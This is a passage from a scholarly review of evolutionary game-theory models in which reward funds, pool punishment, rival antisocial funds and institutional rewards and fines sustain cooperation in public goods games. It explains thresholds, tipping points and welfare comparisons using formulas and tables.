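In the linear game, a player always gets back less than they contribute, so cooperation can't last once the rewards stop. Sasaki and Uchida studied a public good where a player can get back more than they contribute. Everyone receives 1 if at least k members contribute and 1 − p if fewer do, so p is the amount each member loses when the group misses the threshold k.

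Without rewards, a player's contribution affects the outcome only if exactly k − 1 others contribute. Contributing is worthwhile on average if p times the probability of this is greater than c. One more contribution is very unlikely to be decisive when almost nobody contributes, but it may well be when many people do, though it can also be unnecessary if k is smaller than the group size.

In groups of five with k = 3 and c = 0.1, the probability of being decisive is at most 37.5%, so p must exceed about 0.27 for cooperation to sustain itself. At p = 0.5, contributions fall to zero if fewer than 24% of players contribute at the start. If more do, the population settles with about 76% contributing. Getting past 24% is difficult because a few isolated contributors only lose money.

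A reward fund with the earlier values overcomes this barrier:

1. Among defectors, who receive 0.5 each, a lone rewarder earns 0.55. Rewarders spread even though their groups don't yet reach the threshold.
2. Once nearly everyone is a rewarder, pure cooperators earn more by not paying into the fund. They replace the rewarders.
3. Defectors spread among the pure cooperators, but only until they make up about 24% of the population. Beyond that point, too many groups are at risk of missing the threshold for defection to be profitable.
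4. Rewarders can't return, because they would need defectors to exceed 52%.

The fund is then empty, but about 91% of groups still reach the threshold. Players earn 0.88 on average, compared with 0.5 when everyone defects.

The result is stronger if the threshold requires all five members to contribute. Cooperation can then sustain itself whenever p exceeds c, which is 0.1 here. At p = 0.5 without a fund, about two-thirds of players would have to contribute at the start to sustain cooperation. With a fund, the population reaches 100% pure cooperators from any starting mixture that includes all three strategies, and a defector would then lose 0.5 to save 0.1.

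The result therefore requires a fund that is profitable enough for a lone rewarder, a threshold of more than one contributor, and a large enough loss from missing that threshold. If p is too small, cooperation can't survive without the fund, and the cycle continues. For k = 3, the cycle may settle into a regular oscillation.

Sasaki and Uchida point out that second-order free-riding is useful here, although most earlier models treat it as something to suppress. Pure cooperators complete the transition by ending payments that the population no longer needs. This suggests that temporary rewards can be enough when the public good gives people a reason to contribute once others do. The result gives no reason to expect the same for a linear public good, so an institution's designer would need to know which kind of public good is involved before ending a scheme. The model also assumes fixed values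 of p and k, which might be hard to estimate in practice.

### From a reward fund to pool punishment

Sasaki, Uchida and Chen asked whether a reward fund could help establish a punishment fund in a linear game, where cooperation and rewards would otherwise collapse together. Their punishers contribute to the public good and pay in advance for fines on defectors and pure cooperators. Punishment can sustain itself once it is common, but a few punishers among many defectors pay for the fines with almost no effect.

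In the example used in the paper, the public good has r = 3 and the reward fund doubles payments of 1. Each punisher pays 0.1 and thereby imposes a fine of 0.16 on every defector and pure cooperator in the group. Rewarders are exempt. Crucially, punishers also get twice as large a share of the reward fund as other contributors do, although they pay nothing into it. For groups of five, the payoffs are:

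| Established population | Its payoff | Lone defector | Lone pure cooperator | Lone rewarder | Lone punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors | 0 | – | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Pure cooperators | 2 | 2.4 | – | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Rewarders | 3 | 2.4 | 3.6 | – | 4.57 |
| Punishers | 1.9 | 1.76 | 1.36 | 1.22 | – |

Rewarders can invade a population of defectors, but punishers can't. A lone punisher in a population of rewarders earns more than the rewarders, because it receives a double share of the fund and pays only 0.1 for punishment. Once punishers are common, no other strategy can invade them.

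Sasaki, Uchida and Chen also simulated a population that starts with 40% pure cooperators, about 30% defectors and 30% rewarders, with one punisher in every 10,000 players. The three common strategies initially cycle as before. Punishers gradually spread during the cycle, and their fines drive out the pure cooperators. The rewarders then disappear too, since they pay more than punishers and collect less. Eventually everyone is a punisher and the reward fund no longer exists.

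Players earn 1.9 in this final state, compared with 3 when they were rewarders. But if the reward fund's growth came from outside, the outsider was adding 1 per player, so the rewarders' net gain was only 2. In that case, replacing them with punishers lowers society's net gain by only 0.1 per player and removes the need for outside money.

The double share allows punishers to spread from small numbers. Without it, a rare punisher would receive the same rewards as a pure cooperator but also pay 0.1 for punishment, so it would always do worse. The minimum bonus depends on the costs and multiplication factors. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen found the same transition with other group sizes, nonlinear public goods and many starting mixtures, as long as the bonus was large enough.

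Fining pure cooperators is equally important, because if punishers fine only defectors, pure cooperators save 0.1 without penalty and spread among the punishers. The population then cycles from pure cooperators to defectors, rewarders and punishers, and back to pure cooperators.

The transition also occurs if players can stay out of the game for a fixed payoff of 1. Without a reward fund, the population cycles among pure cooperators, defectors and people who stay out, and a few punishers can't invade. A sufficiently productive reward fund lets rare rewarders enter this cycle, and punishers then enter too. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen consider the version without the option to stay out more relevant to problems such as climate change, which nobody can opt out of.

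They compare the disappearance of the reward fund to the end of subsidies for green cars or eco-friendly homes once people have changed their behaviour. This example illustrates a temporary reward, but governments usually pay for such subsidies out of taxes. The comparison is not evidence that voluntary funds have led to systems of punishment.

The model also assumes much of the institution it is meant to explain. The reward fund must favour punishers before any exist, and the punishment fund must treat contributors who don't pay for punishment as offenders. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen acknowledge that they don't explain how people come to disapprove of these second-order free-riders. They do show that a group with these rules could move from defection to pool punishment without a large coordinated start.

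### Paying only those who pay in

A more direct way to protect the reward fund is to exclude second-order free-riders from it. If only rewarders share the money, each receives c′r′ regardless of how many pure cooperators there are. With Sasaki and Uchida's values, a rewarder then always earns 0.15 more than a pure cooperator and at least 0.05 more than a defector in any group, so rewarders take over and stay. Sasaki and Unemi also report that a simple second-order sanction can make a population of rewarders globally stable, meaning that any mixture containing rewarders ends up consisting only of them.

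Pure cooperators don't have to be excluded from the rewards completely. Suppose that a pure cooperator receives a fraction w of a rewarder's share. In groups of five with r′ = 2.5, a population of rewarders resists pure cooperators if w is below about 0.71, so a reduction of 30% is enough to protect an established fund. A few rewarders can invade a population of pure cooperators only if w is below 0.375, so restarting payments after everyone has stopped takes a reduction of more than 62.5%.

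These results agree with *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation*, which finds that rewards for contributing don't maintain cooperation unless the people who provide them are rewarded too. The threshold game is an exception because the public good itself gives players a reason to keep contributing.

Excluding pure cooperators takes extra work, since someone must track payments to the fund as well as contributions to the public good. A fund might also distinguish between large and small contributions. In *Evolution of cooperation and costly incentives in the continuous snowdrift game* (2016), players choose how much to invest in a shared benefit and how much to donate to a reward fund, and the rewards rise with their investment. This would discourage people from contributing a token amount just to qualify, but it wouldn't by itself stop them from leaving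 the donations to others.

Under full exclusion, each rewarder effectively gets back their own payment multiplied by r′, so the fund no longer transfers money between contributors. It becomes a profitable investment open only to people who contribute to the public good, and it discourages defection only as long as defectors have nothing similar. dos Santos (2015), in *The evolution of anti-social rewarding and its countermeasures in public goods games*, found that cooperation breaks down when defectors can run their own fund, even if contributors can punish those who stop paying into the contributors' fund.

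## Models in which free-riders run reward funds too

Defectors have as much reason as contributors to set up a members-only fund, because its members get their own money back with a profit. But Pal and Hilbe found that in peer rewarding, players seldom gain by rewarding defectors. If the two funds are equally productive, rewards favour whichever side is more numerous. In a well-mixed population, cooperation then survives only if rewarding cooperators start as a majority. On a grid, they can form clusters where they are the majority, and rewards can then help cooperation spread, though they also make it harder for the first few cooperators to get started.

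Defectors can reward each other without money or an organisation. In *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations* (2017), dos Santos and Jorge Peña give bacteria as an example. Many species release molecules, such as iron-binding siderophores, that other strains can exploit, while some molecules benefit only the strain that makes them. A strain that stopped making the shared molecules but kept making the exclusive ones would resemble a group of defectors with a reward fund.

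### Why equal funds cancel out

In the last section's example of a fund that triples payments of 0.4, rewarders earn 2.8 each and a lone defector among them earns 2.4. Suppose the defector can also pay 0.4 into a fund of its own and collect the whole 1.2, so that it earns 3.2. Everyone then makes a profit of 0.8 from a fund, and the defector is 0.4 ahead of the rewarders, as it would be without any rewards.

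Sanctions against contributors who stop paying into their own fund do not affect a rival fund, so they did not prevent the breakdown that dos Santos found in 2015. Cooperation recovered only if the sanctions were combined with a disadvantage for groups of defectors. For instance, contributors might be better at rewarding each other than defectors are. In the example, the defector falls behind if its fund returns less than double the money paid in. Alternatively, the amount that players can invest in rewards might depend on the public good they have just produced, so groups of contributors could invest more than groups of defectors.

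The breakdown therefore occurs when cooperators and free-riders are evenly matched. A reward fund protects cooperation only if it is more profitable than whatever free-riders can arrange among themselves. Other kinds of evidence are needed to show how well free-riders organise in practice.

### Members-only funds without self-rewarding

Szolnoki and Perc replied later in 2015 with a model that has four strategies. Besides pure cooperators and pure defectors, it includes rewarding cooperators and rewarding defectors, who each pay 1 into a members-only fund for their own side.

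The public good multiplies each contribution of 1 by r₁, and both funds multiply payments by r₂. A member makes a profit of r₂ − 1 if the group contains at least one other member of the same fund, while a lone member gets the payment back. Members therefore never lose money by joining a fund, and when r₂ is above 1, the two pure strategies, which join neither fund, die out.

The ban on self-rewarding gives cooperators a chance that they don't have in the example above. Let z be the share of rewarding cooperators in a well-mixed population and n the group size. A rewarding cooperator goes without a reward only if all n − 1 partners are defectors, and a rewarding defector only if all of them are cooperators. On average, a rewarding cooperator's payoff exceeds a rewarding defector's by

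r₁/n − 1 + (r₂ − 1)[zⁿ⁻¹ − (1 − z)ⁿ⁻¹]

Dos Santos and Peña call this the gain function. The term r₁/n − 1 is the usual loss from contributing to the public good, and the rest is the difference in expected rewards. When the two strategies are equally common, the bracket is zero, so the rewards cancel out however large they are, and defectors win whenever r₁ is below n. Szolnoki and Perc, who used groups of five, likewise found that rewarding defectors take over if r₁ is below 5 when both strategies start out equally common.

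Once everyone is a rewarding cooperator, a lone defector has nobody to share a fund with. It does worse than the cooperators if

r₁/n + r₂ > 2

When r₂ is high enough, the population is bistable, meaning it ends up as either all rewarding cooperators or all rewarding defectors, depending on where it starts. With r₁ = 3 and groups of five, r₂ has to exceed 1.4. To take over, cooperators then need to start at about 80% of the population if r₂ is 2, 63% if it is 4 and 54% if it is 10. In a well-mixed population, larger rewards always lower this tipping point, but never to 50%.

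Both sides of the dispute agree on these results. They disagree about what happens when players interact mainly with their neighbours.

### How clusters help cooperators

Szolnoki and Perc placed the four strategies at random on a square grid in equal proportions. The r₁ that cooperators need to survive, 3.74 without rewards, fell steadily as r₂ increased, even though a higher r₂ also made the defectors' fund more productive. At r₁ = 3.5, raising r₂ alone moved the population from all rewarding defectors to all rewarding cooperators, and both survived only in a fairly narrow range of r₂ in between.

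The proposed explanation is that defectors can't collect rewards and exploit contributors at the same time. Defectors who cluster together receive rewards but have no contributions to share, and they lose their rewards if they spread out among cooperators. Cooperators who cluster together benefit from both the fund and the public good.

Szolnoki and Perc also started some simulations with a broad stripe of each strategy, using r₁ = 3.8, to see how this works at a border between strategies. Each row below compares the payoffs of a cooperator and an adjacent defector, calculated from their rules and summed over the five groups each player belongs to.

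| Where they meet | Cooperator, no rewards | Defector, no rewards | Cooperator, r₂ = 2 | Defector, r₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone defector among cooperators | 12.5 | 15.2 | 17.5 | 15.2 |
| A straight border | 8.7 | 5.3 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| A lone cooperator among defectors | −1.2 | 1.5 | −1.2 | 6.5 |

Along a straight border, cooperators earn more than defectors even without rewards, and the rewards add 4 to both sides' earnings. But without rewards the border doesn't stay straight, because a defector that gets in among the cooperators earns more than they do, and its neighbours copy it. With rewards at r₂ = 2, such a defector earns less than its neighbours, so the border stays straight and the cooperators advance because they earn more along it.

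By this calculation, a lone defector falls behind only if r₂ exceeds about 1.54. The simulations fit this reasonably well. Without rewards, the border broke up almost at once and only small clusters of cooperators survived. At r₂ = 1.3, both strategies survived, but the clusters were larger. At r₂ = 2, the strategies did not mix and cooperators took over the grid. Szolnoki and Perc also measured the width of the zone where both strategies were present, averaging over 100 runs on a smaller grid. The zone kept widening until it covered the grid when rewards were small, but stopped growing when they were large.

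This is good evidence that equally productive funds can help cooperators who already have enough neighbours like themselves. The result depends on the ban on self-rewarding. If lone members could multiply their own payments, every member of either fund would make the same profit in every group, and the threshold would return to 3.74.

Rewards put a lone rewarding cooperator further behind, as the bottom row of the table shows. Without rewards, its payoff is 2.7 below its neighbours', and at r₂ = 2 it is 7.7 below. Under Szolnoki and Perc's imitation rule, this lowers the probability that a neighbour considering whether to copy it will do so from about 0.4% to less than one in a million. They describe the final states on the grid as fully independent of the initial conditions, but this can hardly hold for a population that starts with one rewarding cooperator.

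Szolnoki and Perc tested how much the result depends on local clusters by replacing some of the grid's links with random ones, keeping r₂ at 2. Defectors took over at higher values of r₁ than before, but even with every link replaced, the threshold stayed below 5, the value for a well-mixed population. With up to half of the links replaced, they report, rewards still helped cooperators more than the grid alone would have. Even the network with every link replaced isn't well mixed, because players keep the same partners throughout, so the test is better evidence about long-distance ties than about groups whose membership keeps changing.

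Perc and colleagues repeated the conclusion in a section of their 2017 review headed "Lack of adverse effects with antisocial rewarding". They argued that strategies which bring similar players together always increase the long-term benefits of cooperation, even when those strategies are meant to promote antisocial behaviour. Dos Santos and Peña's analysis, published the same year, contradicts the claim that this always happens.

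### When cooperation has to start from nothing

Dos Santos and Peña kept the members-only funds and the ban on self-rewarding but left out the pure strategies. They described the population's structure by a single number, scaled relatedness (κ), instead of simulating one particular grid.

In a structured population, a player's neighbours are more likely than average to share its strategy, so helping them can help the strategy spread. But neighbours also compete with one another, so helping them can strengthen a player's closest rivals. Scaled relatedness measures the balance of these two effects. In dos Santos and Peña's model, rewarding cooperation becomes more common if

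(effect on the player's own payoff) + κ × (total effect on its partners' payoffs) > 0

In a very large well-mixed population, κ is zero, so only the player's own payoff counts. On a large square grid, κ is about 0.25 if one player at a time dies and its neighbours compete to fill the place (death-birth updating). In a population divided into many groups of five with little migration between them, it is about 0.17. Under some other updating rules, the two effects cancel exactly, and population structure makes no difference to cooperation.

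A population of rewarding defectors is hard to change because a lone cooperator gives up r₂ in return for r₁/n, its own share of what it contributes. Its partners gain (n − 1)r₁/n in total. Cooperation can therefore spread from nothing only if κ exceeds

(nr₂ − r₁) / ((n − 1)r₁)

A population of rewarding cooperators can resist defectors if κ exceeds a lower value,

(n(2 − r₂) − r₁) / ((n − 1)r₁)

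Between these two critical values, the population is bistable. Raising r₂ lowers the value needed to keep cooperation going but raises the value needed to start it. This happens because players receive rewards only when they meet others like themselves, so those using a rare strategy go unrewarded. Larger rewards increase this disadvantage and so protect whichever strategy is common, whether cooperation or defection.

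Without rewards (r₂ = 1), the two critical values are the same, and the value needed to start cooperation is at its lowest. So if defectors can match the contributors' reward fund, contributors in this model can spread from very small numbers most easily without rewards. If r₂ is larger than r₁, a population of rewarding defectors can resist cooperation even at κ = 1, the top of κ's usual range.

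On a large grid with groups of five, cooperation can start from nothing if r₂ is below 0.4r₁, and it can sustain itself if r₂ is above 2 − 0.4r₁. The table gives the tipping points derived from the model, which are the levels above which cooperation takes over.

| r₁ | r₂ | Well-mixed population | Large grid (κ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (no rewards) | Defection always wins | Defection always wins |
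| 2 | 2 | 88% | 74% |
| 2 | 4 | 68% | 62% |
| 3.5 | 1 (no rewards) | Defection always wins | Cooperation always wins |
| 3.5 | 2 | 74% | 16% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 60% | 31% |

As r₂ increases, the tipping point moves towards 50%. This helps cooperators where they would otherwise need a larger majority, but it harms them on the grid at r₁ = 3.5, where cooperation would spread from any starting point if neither side had a fund. When the funds are much more productive than the public good, the outcome depends mostly on which side is larger.

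### When neighbours make cooperation harder

Dos Santos and Peña checked their predictions in simulations of 400 players in groups of five, some with random partners and some on a grid. Every player began with the same probability of choosing rewarding cooperation, and small random changes arose as strategies evolved. Cooperation generally spread when the starting probability was above the predicted tipping point and disappeared when it was below.

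| r₁ | r₂ | Tipping point, well-mixed | Tipping point, grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The grid makes cooperation much easier to establish when r₁ and r₂ are both 4.5, but slightly harder when r₁ is 1.1 and r₂ is 8.

The second result is surprising because a group always earns more if everyone chooses rewarding cooperation than if everyone chooses rewarding defection. It is possible because one player's switch to cooperation can leave that player's partners worse off overall. Suppose that three of the partners are rewarding cooperators and one is a rewarding defector. If the player also chooses rewarding defection, the lone defector gains a reward worth 7, and the three cooperators keep theirs because they still have each other. The four partners lose 0.22 each from the public good, or 0.88 in total, which is less than the defector gains. On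 a grid, where partners' payoffs count, this works against cooperation. With r₁ and r₂ both at 4.5, the lone defector would gain a reward worth 3.5, but the four partners would lose a total of 3.6 from the public good, so the player's defection never benefits them overall.

In groups of five, the gain function implies that more structure can harm cooperation only if r₂ − 1 is more than about 2.1 times r₁. At r₁ = 3.5, r₂ would have to be above 8.3. The payoffs also differ little in the case that dos Santos and Peña simulated, where players earn 7.1 each if everyone chooses rewarding cooperation and 7 if everyone chooses rewarding defection. The case disproves the claim that bringing similar players together always helps, but the difficulty of starting from small numbers seems a more serious problem for anyone designing a fund.

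### Where the two analyses differ

In a well-mixed population, the different assumptions of the two models lead to the same results. In a structured population they need not.

| Assumption | Szolnoki and Perc | Dos Santos and Peña |
|---|---|---|
| Starting population | Many players of each strategy | Everyone the same, with slightly different newcomers |
| Strategies | Pure: a player always acts the same way | Mixed: a player cooperates with some probability |
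| Effect of payoffs | Strong | Weak |
| Groups on the grid | Five overlapping groups per player | One group per player |
| How strategies spread on the grid | A player copies a neighbour | Neighbours compete to fill an empty place |

Differences in the starting population and the type of strategy probably explain much of the disagreement. Szolnoki and Perc scatter thousands of committed rewarding cooperators over a grid, so some land next to each other and can start a cluster. In dos Santos and Peña's analysis, everyone might cooperate 10% of the time, and a newcomer slightly more often. No block of committed cooperators ever appears, so each small increase in cooperation has to be advantageous.

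The models also differ in the r₁ that cooperation requires without rewards. On a large grid, it must exceed 2.5 in dos Santos and Peña's model and 3.74 in Szolnoki and Perc's. At r₁ = 3.5, rewards therefore make cooperation possible in Szolnoki and Perc's model but hinder it in dos Santos and Peña's. The strength of selection, the overlapping groups and the way strategies spread could all contribute to this difference, and comparing the two papers can't separate their effects. Dos Santos and Peña expect the overlapping groups to matter little. The equations of Wang and colleagues cover pure strategies in overlapping groups under weak selection, so applying them to rival reward funds would help to isolate the effect of selection strength.

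The papers' conclusions are closer than their titles suggest. At r₁ = 3.5 and r₂ = 2, dos Santos and Peña's model has a tipping point of about 16% on a large grid. Szolnoki and Perc's population starts above that level, with a quarter of its players as rewarding cooperators. The comparison is rough, because a quarter of the players cooperating all the time isn't the same as everyone cooperating a quarter of the time. Still, dos Santos and Peña describe their results as in line with the finding that larger rewards help once cooperators are fairly common.

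A stronger reason to doubt that the grid simulations refute dos Santos's original result is that his 2015 model included second-order free-riders, who could benefit from a fund without paying into it. Szolnoki and Perc excluded such players from the rewards, as did dos Santos and Peña. Neither paper shows whether clusters would protect a fund open to all contributors, which would have to withstand second-order free-riders as well as a rival fund.

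### Weakening the defectors' fund

Dos Santos and Peña conclude that where partners are unrelated or rewards are large, cooperation still needs extra protection, such as excluding those who don't pay or giving contributors a more productive fund. A more productive fund can greatly reduce the share of the population that rewarding cooperators need to make up at the start. In a well-mixed population with groups of five, r₁ = 3 and a contributors' fund that triples payments of 1, that share is about 68% if the defectors' fund also triples its money, about 26% if it only doubles the money, and about 5% if the defectors have no fund.

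The ban on self-rewarding then hurts cooperators, because it still prevents a single rewarding cooperator from spreading. If lone members of both funds could keep their multiplied payments, rewarding cooperators in this example would win from any starting point as long as the defectors' fund multiplied its money by less than 2.6. If the two funds were equally productive, the same change would let defectors win from any starting point. Whether allowing self-rewarding would help cooperators therefore depends on how much more productive their fund is than the defectors' fund.

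## Models in which an outside institution pays the rewards

An outside institution can fund rewards from compulsory fees or other people's money, so contributors can't leave the funding to each other as they can with a voluntary fund. But with a fixed budget, each contributor's reward shrinks as cooperation spreads, and some players may keep defecting. If the budget is spent on fines instead, the fine for each remaining defector grows as cooperation spreads. Fines also need a smaller budget, but they make people poorer, so the policy that produces the most cooperation may not leave the population best off.

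In Sasaki's model, the institution can bar anyone who doesn't pay the entrance fee. Cooperators and defectors pay the same fee, so the fee doesn't affect which of them earns more. The institution has to raise the budget, pay for its own upkeep and find out who contributed.

An institution that makes mistakes in monitoring has to offer larger rewards. With r = 3 and groups of five, a player gains 0.4 by defecting, so a reward of just over 0.4 makes contributing worthwhile. If the institution misjudges 10% of contributors and 10% of defectors, the reward has to exceed 0.5, because contributors then receive it 90% of the time and defectors 10% of the time.

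### How far a fixed budget goes

In *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015), the institution has a budget of δ per player, which it divides equally among the contributors in each group. In a group of five with δ = 0.2, the budget is 1. A lone contributor receives all of it, while five contributors receive 0.2 each.

Suppose that a share x of a well-mixed population contributes. A group of n players pays out nδ unless it has no contributors, which happens with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, and the average group has nx contributors. Dividing the average payout by the average number of contributors gives the expected reward:

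δ[1 − (1 − x)ⁿ]/x = δ[1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + … + (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹]

The reward falls from nδ when contributors are very rare to δ when everyone contributes. The loss from contributing, c(1 − r/n), stays the same throughout. There are therefore three possible outcomes:

- If δ is below c(1 − r/n)/n, everyone ends up defecting.
- If δ is above c(1 − r/n), everyone ends up contributing.
- In between, the population settles at a mixture of the two.

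In the example the two thresholds are 0.08 and 0.4. With a budget of 0.2 per player, about 48% of players end up contributing, whatever the starting point. As with a voluntary fund, the rewards are largest when contributors are scarce, but here nobody can stop paying, so the population doesn't cycle.

If fees fund a reward budget of 0.4 per player and everyone contributes, each player pays 0.4 and gets 0.4 back, so the scheme adds nothing to the cost of contributing, which is 1. Only defectors lose the fee. An outside donor would have to keep paying 0.4 per player for as long as the scheme lasted.

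### Rewarding first and punishing later

Chen and colleagues also let the institution spend its budget on fines, divided equally among a group's defectors, so each defector loses more when there are fewer of them. A fine costs the institution as much as it takes from the defector. The table gives the average reward or fine in groups of five with δ = 0.2.

| Share of the population contributing | Reward per contributor | Fine per defector |
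|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 75% | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Almost all | 0.2 | 1 |

A reward or a fine makes contributing worthwhile when it exceeds 0.4. Rewards can therefore get cooperation started but can't get everyone to contribute. Fines can sustain full cooperation, but the population reaches it only if more than about 52% of players contribute at the start.

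Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy at any moment is to spend the whole budget on whichever incentive is larger. If rewards and fines are equally effective per unit spent, the institution should switch from rewards to fines when half of the population contributes, regardless of r or the budget. If fines are 1.5 times as effective, institutions overseeing groups of five should switch when about 38% contribute. The combined policy is weakest at the switching point, and in the example a budget of about 0.21 is enough to move the population past it. Rewards or fines alone would need a budget of 0.4 to guarantee full cooperation from any starting point.

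The policy is also cheap to maintain. Chen and colleagues calculated the cost of restoring full cooperation after one defector appeared. Rewards alone cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as fines or the combined policy, because the institution has to pay nearly everyone instead of fining one person. Their simulated populations had 10,000 players, and the difference grows with population size. However, these figures measure the institution's spending. If fees fund the rewards, most of the money goes back to the people who paid it, so the figures are better evidence of the budget an institution needs than of the cost to society.

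On a grid, the combined policy worked with an even smaller budget. With r = 2 and δ = 0.22, cooperation spread from a single cooperator to the whole population, whereas a well-mixed population would need a δ of about 0.31. With the same budget, rewards alone produced small clusters of cooperators mixed with defectors. In these simulations, the institution responds to each neighbourhood separately, so it can start fining defectors around an established cluster while still rewarding isolated cooperators elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that cooperation was harder to establish when the institution knew only the overall share of cooperators.

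They also note that people in experiments tend to switch from rewards to punishment as contributions fall, whereas in the model it is better to switch as contributions rise.

### When players can stay out

In *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* (2012), Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues studied a fixed budget in a game that players could decline to join. As in Sasaki's later model, contributors get nothing back from their own contributions, so the thresholds when everyone has to take part are c/n and c, or 0.2 and 1 in groups of five with c = 1.

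When players can stay out of the game, defectors still replace cooperators, but players then leave because a game full of defectors isn't worth the entrance fee. Cooperation can start again once few players remain. Without incentives, defectors soon return and the cycle repeats.

Fines end this cycle at any budget above c/n. A lone defector among cooperators is fined the group's whole budget, so defectors can't return once everyone is cooperating. Rare random changes in behaviour eventually lead the population to full cooperation, even if everyone starts out defecting. The budget needed to guarantee full cooperation is therefore a fifth of that needed in the compulsory game.

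The option to stay out helps cooperation much less when the institution uses rewards. When everyone cooperates, each player's reward is only the per-player budget, so defecting still earns more unless that budget exceeds c. For budgets just above c/n, the option to stay out reduces cooperation to zero. Players are still slightly better off than in the compulsory game, where they would lose money on average.

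When everyone cooperates, the institution returns the extra fee to players under the reward scheme but keeps it under the punishment scheme, even though there is nobody to punish. In Sasaki and colleagues' numerical example, with r = 3 and a basic entrance fee of 0.5, a reward budget of just over 1 produces full cooperation and leaves each player with 1.5. A punishment budget of just over 0.2 does the same but leaves each player with about 1.3. Rewards therefore leave players with more, but only if the institution can collect five times as much in advance. The punishment scheme would lose this disadvantage if the institution returned unused fees.

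A budget below the theoretical threshold may still have some effect on real people. In a laboratory game with weak incentives and an option to leave, *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* found that small fines increased cooperation significantly, while rewards alone brought only small improvements.

### When players make mistakes

Fines cost players little as long as almost nobody defects. Dong, Sasaki and Zhang (2019), in *The competitive advantage of institutional reward*, asked what happens if some people defect by mistake. In their model, imitation works as before, but players also choose a strategy at random with probability μ. If f_C and f_D are the fitness of cooperators and defectors, the share of cooperators changes at the rate

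x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D) + (μ/2)(1 − x) − (μ/2)x

The last two terms represent chance switches from defection to cooperation and from cooperation to defection. These switches push the population towards an even split, so neither full cooperation nor full defection can last.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the model with groups of four, r = 2 and c = 1. Everyone pays a compulsory fee, which the institution spends on rewards or fines. Without errors, the lower and upper thresholds are 0.125 and 0.5. The table compares two fees, with results calculated from their equation. As in their paper, fitness changes by half as much as payoffs.

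| Fee per player | Errors (μ) | Cooperation with rewards | Average payoff with rewards | Cooperation with fines | Average payoff with fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 46% | 0.43 | 100% (from a high enough start) | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 48% | 0.46 | 37% | −0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 76% | 0.76 | 94% | 0.22 |

At the lower fee, fines do better than rewards when there are no errors and enough people cooperate at the start. With errors, cooperation under fines falls to 37%, and players lose money because they pay both the fee and the fines. At the higher fee, fines still produce more cooperation than rewards, but players earn less than a third as much.

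Without errors, a mixture of rewards and fines gives the highest payoff when the fee is between the two thresholds. At a fee of 0.25, for instance, the institution can spend two-thirds of its budget on rewards and still deter defectors from entering a cooperative population, leaving each player with about 0.92. Even small errors make this mixture fail, because its fines are only just large enough to deter defectors. At μ = 0.01, rewards are best at low and high fees, and fines or a mixture are best in between. At μ = 0.1, Dong and colleagues found that rewards gave the highest payoff at every fee, and in every combination of group size and r they tested. They report the same result when the institution sometimes rewards a defector or punishes a cooperator.

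Part of the advantage of rewards comes from the assumption that the institution never returns unused money. If it did, fines at the higher fee with μ = 0.1 would leave players with about 0.70 instead of 0.22. Rewards would still leave them with slightly more, 0.76. At the lower fee there is almost no unused money to return, so the result there is much stronger evidence against fines.

Dong and colleagues argue that groups with higher payoffs are more likely to survive than groups that merely cooperate more, so they compare average payoffs. But their equation doesn't include competition between groups, so it can show which groups would be richer but not whether their institutions would spread.

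### The smallest reward that works

An institution can also promise each contributor a fixed reward and let its total spending vary. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, study this kind of incentive in populations small enough for chance to matter. New strategies appear rarely, so nearly everyone usually behaves the same way, and the level of cooperation is the share of time that the population spends cooperating. To achieve a level ω, the incentive must be at least

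D + ln[ω/(1 − ω)]/[(N − 1)β]

where D is the average gain from defecting, N is the population size and β measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. The incentive has to offset the gain from defecting and also provide a margin against chance.

For a public goods game with r = 3, groups of five and a population of 100, D is about 0.42. Reaching 90% cooperation requires a reward of 0.45 if β = 1, and 0.65 if β = 0.1. The institution therefore needs to offer more to people who respond weakly to payoffs. The model assumes that the institution knows exactly how many people are cooperating.

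Duong and colleagues count costs only while cooperators and defectors are both present. They leave out the rewards an institution would keep paying once everyone contributed, which in this example would be at least 45 per round. Fines cost nothing at that stage, so the omission understates only the cost of rewards in a permanent scheme.

In *Coevolutionary dynamics of population and institutional rewards in public goods games* (Hua and Liu, 2023), an institution lowers its rewards as cooperation spreads. Each player pays a fee δ, and the rewards equal the total fees multiplied by a strength that the institution adjusts between a minimum and a maximum. The strength changes at a rate proportional to u(1 − x) − x, where x is the share of contributors, so it stops changing when x = u/(1 + u).

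In one example, with r = 3, groups of five, δ = 0.2 and u = 2, two-thirds of the population ends up contributing and the reward strength settles at about 1.34. The level of cooperation in this case depends only on the institution's rule for adjusting rewards. A more productive public good would lower the reward needed, but the institution would then cut the reward, so the level of cooperation would not change.

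Hua and Liu also report that full cooperation can need only the minimum reward strength, which is a multiplier. In their example the minimum is 0.5. Each contributor pays a fee of 1 and gets 0.5 back, which is more than the 0.4 gained by defecting. A fee of just over 0.4, returned in full to contributors, would have the same effect without losing half the money, so using the minimum multiplier does not minimize the cost of the scheme.

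### Why more cooperation can mean less welfare

Most researchers in this area study how to get the most cooperation or how to get it at the lowest cost. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) argues that these are the wrong goals if incentives use up more than the extra cooperation is worth. The alternative is to maximise social welfare, which is the population's total payoff minus what the institution spends.

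Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, apply this measure to the public goods game. Suppose that i of N players contribute, and that the institution spends θ on each incentive, which changes the recipient's payoff by aθ. Social welfare is then

- i[(r − 1)c + (a − 1)θ] with rewards
- i(r − 1)c − (N − i)(1 + a)θ with fines

Each contribution adds (r − 1)c to welfare. If a = 1, a reward is only a transfer. A fine reduces welfare through both the institution's spending and the defector's loss.

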